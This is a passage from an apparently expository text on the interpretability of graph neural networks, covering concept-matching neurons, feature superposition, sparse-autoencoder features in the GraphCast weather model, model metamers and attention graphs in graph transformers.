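averaged over many graphs. The first factor is the overlap measure that Bau and colleagues used for image networks, and the second is the share of the neuron's activity that falls inside the concept. In the four-node graph, only C fits the concept "has three neighbours". Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 1, 3 and 0 at A, B, C and D. With a threshold of 0, the score is 1/2 × 3/4, or 0.375. With a threshold of 2, it rises to 0.75. The method picks the best threshold for each neuron. Because there are too many combined concepts to try, it keeps only the most promising at each length and extends those.

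On the MUTAG molecules, one neuron matched NO₂ groups with a score of 0.93, and another responded to carbon rings. On another dataset, made up of film-actor networks labelled as action or romance, almost every active neuron depended on how many neighbours a node had, and many matched a concept perfectly. A neuron that responded to nodes with at most seven neighbours pushed the prediction towards action, while one that responded to nodes with at most five pushed it towards romance.

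The name "carbon ring" may be misleading. The concepts describe a node and its surroundings, and a message-passing network can't in general distinguish a chain of atoms that closes into a ring from one that doesn't. In molecules where most carbons belong to a ring, a neuron that responds to carbons with carbon neighbours would highlight the rings.

Xuanyuan and colleagues consider their neurons more interpretable than those that earlier studies found in image and language models, and attribute this to their networks having at most three layers. However, they used their own concepts and their own score, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the earlier studies. The neurons that contributed most to distinguishing the classes scored only about 0.5. Removing neurons one by one measured their importance poorly, because several neurons often detected nearly the same thing. The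 MUTAG network, for example, had at least three neurons that detected NO₂.

Longer training made the neurons harder to interpret. A network trained on MUTAG had the same test accuracy after 100 passes through the training data as after 400, but its neurons matched concepts much better after 100. On a set of Reddit discussions, the first 50 passes improved accuracy and lowered the scores only slightly. After that, the scores dropped sharply and accuracy hardly improved. In networks with ten layers, the average score also fell with depth. But a low score only means that a neuron fits none of the listed concepts. It may respond to something more complicated, or help represent several things at once.

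One way to allow for the second possibility is to look at neurons in groups. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues searched for sets of neurons that are active together at some node, mainly in graphs that the network assigns to one class. Their method, DISCERN, then builds a small graph that comes close to producing that pattern. On the Mutagenicity molecules, removing the atoms where a set was active lowered the predicted probability by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.18 for GNNExplainer's selections, which covered more of each molecule. Keeping only those atoms lowered it by 0.24, compared with 0.14 for GNNExplainer. So these atoms contain evidence that the prediction needs, but those from a single set are often not enough to produce it.

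### Features that share directions

When a network spreads a feature over many neurons, the feature corresponds to a direction in the space of states, meaning a particular combination of entries. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

Suppose a state has two entries and has to store three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's reading is the dot product of the state and the feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If the first two are present, each has a reading of 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel and the state is (0, 0). The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together, but message passing combines features from different nodes. If a node sums the states of three neighbours, each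 with a different feature, the result is (0, 0) and all three features are lost.

Pertl and colleagues measured how often features share directions in trained GNNs. Their graphs contained rings of three, four, five or six nodes, and each graph had two labels. The first was positive if the graph had both a triangle and a hexagon, and the second if it had both a square and a pentagon. Graphs with other pairs, such as a triangle and a pentagon, were negative for both, so detecting a single ring size was not enough to predict either label. The researchers trained three-layer networks with 16 channels per layer, using 250 random seeds for each design.

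To find the direction of a feature such as "this node is in a pentagon", they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the state's entries, and used its weights as the direction. They counted two features as nearly parallel if the cosine of the angle between their directions had an absolute value above 0.9. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one such pair, first in the node states and then after pooling the whole graph.

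| Design | Pooling | Node states | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |

The pairs of features that coincided were usually triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon. Pertl and colleagues explain this by closed walks, which start and end at the same node. In a ring of any size, a walk can step to either neighbour and back. Two extra closed walks, one in each direction around the ring, appear only when the number of steps reaches the ring's length. Detectors for different rings therefore have to reuse many of the same short walks. Lack of space can't be why the features coincided, because four features would fit easily into 16 channels.

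A three-layer network can't follow a walk all the way around a square. It can still solve this task because each ring joins the rest of the graph at only one node, which has extra neighbours, so distances from that node reveal the ring's size. But if a pentagon and a hexagon have the same surroundings, the joining node and the two nodes next to it have identical states in both rings after three layers, and only the nodes further around differ. Some of the parallel directions may therefore represent one feature, such as "in a larger ring", where the researchers looked for two. In about 15% of GCN runs with mean pooling, all four directions were nearly parallel.

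The networks could still be accurate, because the layers after pooling can separate features that are mixed in the node states. In GINs with mean pooling, the pooled directions for triangle and hexagon, which share a label, were aligned, while those for square and pentagon were opposite.

Pertl and colleagues expected maximum pooling to reduce channel sharing. If two ring types use the same channel, the larger value hides the smaller one, so training should favor separate channels. Node-level sharing fell for all three designs, but if each figure comes from 250 runs, only the fall for GCN is clearly larger than chance would produce. For GIN, sharing after pooling became more common.

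Wider layers do not fully remove the overlap between features either. In a second task, the graphs were chains of 20 nodes with 16 possible node types, and the network had to report which types occurred on two adjacent nodes. As the last layer grew wider, the overlap first fell, rose when the width was close to 16, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues attribute the rise to the network using the extra width to form new features before it spreads them out. At large widths, the pooled features were almost perfectly separated, but the node features often overlapped at least as much as random directions would.

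Some networks also never used all their dimensions. A ReLU can set a channel to zero for every graph in the dataset, so the channel carries no information. Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them, made this much less common. The experiments used small artificial graphs, so they show that features can share dimensions even when spare dimensions are available, but not how common this is in networks used in practice.

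### A dictionary of features for a weather model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo superposition by rewriting each state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which forecasts six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in.

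GraphCast converts the weather into states on a mesh of 40,962 nodes around the globe, updates them with 16 layers of message passing, and converts them back. Each node's state has 512 entries. MacMillan and Ouellette ran the model on 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals and recorded 2.39 billion node states after the eighth layer. They then trained the autoencoder to approximate each state $v_i$ as

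$$v_i \approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{4096}\alpha_{ij}\,w_j,\qquad \text{with at most 32 of the }\alpha_{ij}\text{ different from zero}$$

where $b$ is a constant, the vectors $w_j$ are the dictionary, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the activity of feature $j$ at node $i$. Training doesn't use any weather labels, so a person still has to work out what each feature means.

MacMillan and Ouellette compared the features with a crowdsourced dataset of storm outlines. They trained a simple classifier on each feature to predict which mesh nodes lay inside a tropical cyclone. The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best of the 512 original neurons scored 0.01. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida as they moved.

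The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 makes the neurons look less informative than they are. Only about one node in 10,000 lay in a cyclone, so even a low false-alarm rate greatly reduces the F1 score. A classifier that found 95% of the cyclone nodes and wrongly marked 1% of the others would have an F1 of about 0.02. The result shows that no single neuron works as a cyclone detector, though some may well respond to cyclones among other things.

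The autoencoder also helped less with other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30, close to the best features' scores. For atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled pressure pattern keeps weather systems from moving along as usual, no feature scored above 0.1.

### Changing the cyclone feature

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast uses feature 3243 by changing the feature's activity while the model ran. They started a forecast on 28 August 2021, as Ida was intensifying, and multiplied the activity by a fixed factor at every six-hour step for ten days. They left the other features unchanged and kept the part of each state that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that the autoencoder's errors would not affect the forecast.

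Raising the activity strengthened the predicted hurricane, and lowering the activity weakened it. With changes of 5% or 10%, and with a 50% reduction, the storm kept roughly its usual path and died down over land. A 50% increase produced a physically impossible runaway storm. For moderate changes, wind speed and pressure still balanced each other as they do around a real hurricane, so the intervention changed more than the wind speeds. Other cyclones responded similarly.

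Changing the feature changed the forecast, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not establish that the feature represents a complete concept of a hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers may have corrected the altered states, which could explain the physical balance. Scaling other features active in the storm would help show how specific the effect is to this one.

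### Sea ice, random weights and the mesh

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it from the weather, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. Much polar weather follows the same yearly cycle, so a better test would be whether the features also track sea ice in years with unusually little of it.

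They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly rhythms too, because the weather data have them, so a rhythm is not evidence that a model has learned anything. In a comparison by eye of the 20 most active features, those from the random network mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained one looked more like weather.

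The autoencoder treats all nodes alike, and some of its features were active mainly at particular mesh positions, whatever the weather. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by starting with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and splitting every triangle into four, six times over. They kept the edges from every stage so that information could also travel far in one step. As a result, the 12 original corners have 35 neighbours each, while the 30,720 nodes added in the last stage have six. So even on a carefully designed mesh, uneven connections produce some features unrelated to what the model predicts.

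### Cyclone features in other dictionaries

Autoencoders trained from different random starting weights may learn different dictionaries for the same states. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They compared the features with the position, intensity and pressure-field shape of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

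At the eighth layer, the feature that best matched cyclone positions had an F1 between 0.345 and 0.512, depending on which of the five autoencoders was used. Its lead over the second-best feature was large in one autoencoder and almost zero in another. In one of the five, the best feature for position was not the best for pressure. Because the results vary between autoencoders, it would be a mistake to treat feature 3243 as a fixed part of GraphCast.

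The general arrangement did recur in every dictionary. Several features carried information about a cyclone, and some that matched its position also matched its pressure field. Liu and colleagues propose that this arrangement is a more reliable finding than the identity of any one feature. They caution that it might partly reflect the cyclones themselves, because a cyclone's pressure is lowest at its centre.

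Liu and colleagues also held the best position feature of each layer fixed and compared it with the cyclone's present position and its position six hours later. The present position fitted at least as well as the later one up to the seventh layer, but the later one fitted better from the eighth layer on, as one would expect if the network gradually turns the current weather into a forecast. Because they did not change any features, their results show what the features correspond to but not whether GraphCast uses them.

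A simpler technique also shows how the forecast develops. Each layer of GraphCast adds a correction to the existing state, so researchers can pass the state from any layer straight to the final step that converts states into weather. Beylich, Tempest and Craig applied this to GraphCast and two transformer models in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. The idea comes from the "logit lens" for language models, according to LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025). Liu and colleagues report that GraphCast's decoded forecasts improve gradually from layer to layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents a tool for finding directions in GraphCast's states that correspond to weather features.

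### What a fixed mesh makes possible

A sparse autoencoder processes the state of one node at a time, so it does not need a fixed mesh. But a fixed mesh helps people identify what a feature responds to. GraphCast's mesh never changes, so all its inputs share the same coordinates, unlike most sets of graphs. Researchers can therefore average a feature's maps over years and overlay them on records of storms or sea ice.

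Features are harder to interpret in a molecular GNN than in a convolutional network. A feature might be active at one atom in each of 10,000 molecules. To find out what those atoms have in common, a chemist would have to compare their surroundings or use a list of chemical groups, which covers only groups that chemists have already named. For a citation network, it is often unclear what such a list should contain.

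Because the mesh positions are fixed, a feature that is active over the Amazon every day might represent rainforest weather or just that part of the mesh. The cyclone feature more likely represents weather, because it moves with the storms. As with filters that belong to one graph, the findings can't be assumed to hold for another mesh until someone tests them there. GraphCast is good evidence that a GNN can contain features people recognise, but such features may be harder to recognise in a GNN for irregular graphs.

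### Different inputs with matching states

A feature may respond to inputs other than its usual trigger. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for metamers, which are inputs that differ clearly but produce nearly the same internal states. They kept a graph's edges, replaced its node features with random ones, and adjusted the random features step by step until the states after the first layer matched those of the original graph.

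For a GCN on Cora, the resulting word lists had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, where 1 would mean identical lists. The network nevertheless predicted the same class for 96.4% of the documents. The other five designs gave similar results, with 94.6% to 97.1% of predictions unchanged.

Some freedom of this kind is unavoidable. If a node's input has $d$ entries and only $r$ independent directions of change affect its state, small changes in the remaining $d-r$ directions have no effect on it. Cora has 1,433 word features, so in a layer with 64 channels at most 64 directions affect the state and at least 1,369 are free. Widening the layer should reduce this freedom, and Xu and colleagues found that it did. Of the three other changes they tried, adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs designed to fool it, helped most consistently. Matching the states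 of deeper layers allowed the features to differ even more.

A name based on the words that usually activate a feature therefore describes typical documents, and quite different words could produce the same activity. Such matching inputs, called metamers, do not show that graphs are worse than grids in this respect. The technique comes from a study of image and sound networks, where inputs that matched the states of deep layers looked or sounded like noise to people. Xu and colleagues describe their results as a gap between GNNs and human perception, but that description is harder to justify for lists of words than for images or sounds, because nobody perceives the lists as a whole.

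The search worked less well for edges. With a GCN and ChebNet, even generated graphs with almost the same structure as the original kept only about 80% of its predictions. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that these models have no structural metamers, but some must exist, because neither network can distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles. Such pairs may be rare in real data, and a search that has to choose whole edges may miss them.

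### Networks that choose their own connections

A graph transformer can apply learned attention to all pairs of nodes, so information can pass directly between nodes that the input graph does not connect. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined which connections these networks use.

Each layer has one or more attention heads, and each head has a table of weights between all pairs of nodes. El and colleagues averaged the tables within each layer, then multiplied the averaged tables of successive layers. If node A gives B a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and B gives D a weight of 0.4 in the first, the route from D through B to A contributes 0.2. The multiplication adds up all such routes to produce an attention graph, whose edges show how much each node draws on every other.

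They then kept only the strongest edges and compared them with the input graph on seven datasets, including Cora. The F1 score for this comparison was below 4% for networks with unrestricted attention, so the connections these networks used barely overlapped with the citations or links in the data. The score was between 28% and 86% for networks with a built-in bias toward nearby nodes.

In the unrestricted networks, almost all nodes often gave a high attention weight to the same few reference nodes. El and colleagues suggest that the networks classify a node by comparing it with these references, but they did not test this by removing the reference nodes. In the networks that gave more weight to nearby nodes, each node mostly attended to its own features. The two kinds of network reached similar accuracy on datasets where linked nodes tend to have different labels, so accuracy alone would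 not have revealed this difference in attention.

An attention graph is an incomplete record of what a network computes. It leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, as El and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the copy of its own state that each node carries forward, so it understates how much of its own information a node keeps. A high attention weight also has very little effect when the message it multiplies is close to zero. The networks in the study had at most two layers with two heads each, and the averaging may hide more in larger networks.

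Letting information move between any two nodes, rather than only along the input's edges, therefore does not make a network easier to interpret. An ordinary GNN's input graph shows which routes information could have taken, but with an unrestricted transformer, researchers have to recover the routes from the trained network before they can study what information moves along them.
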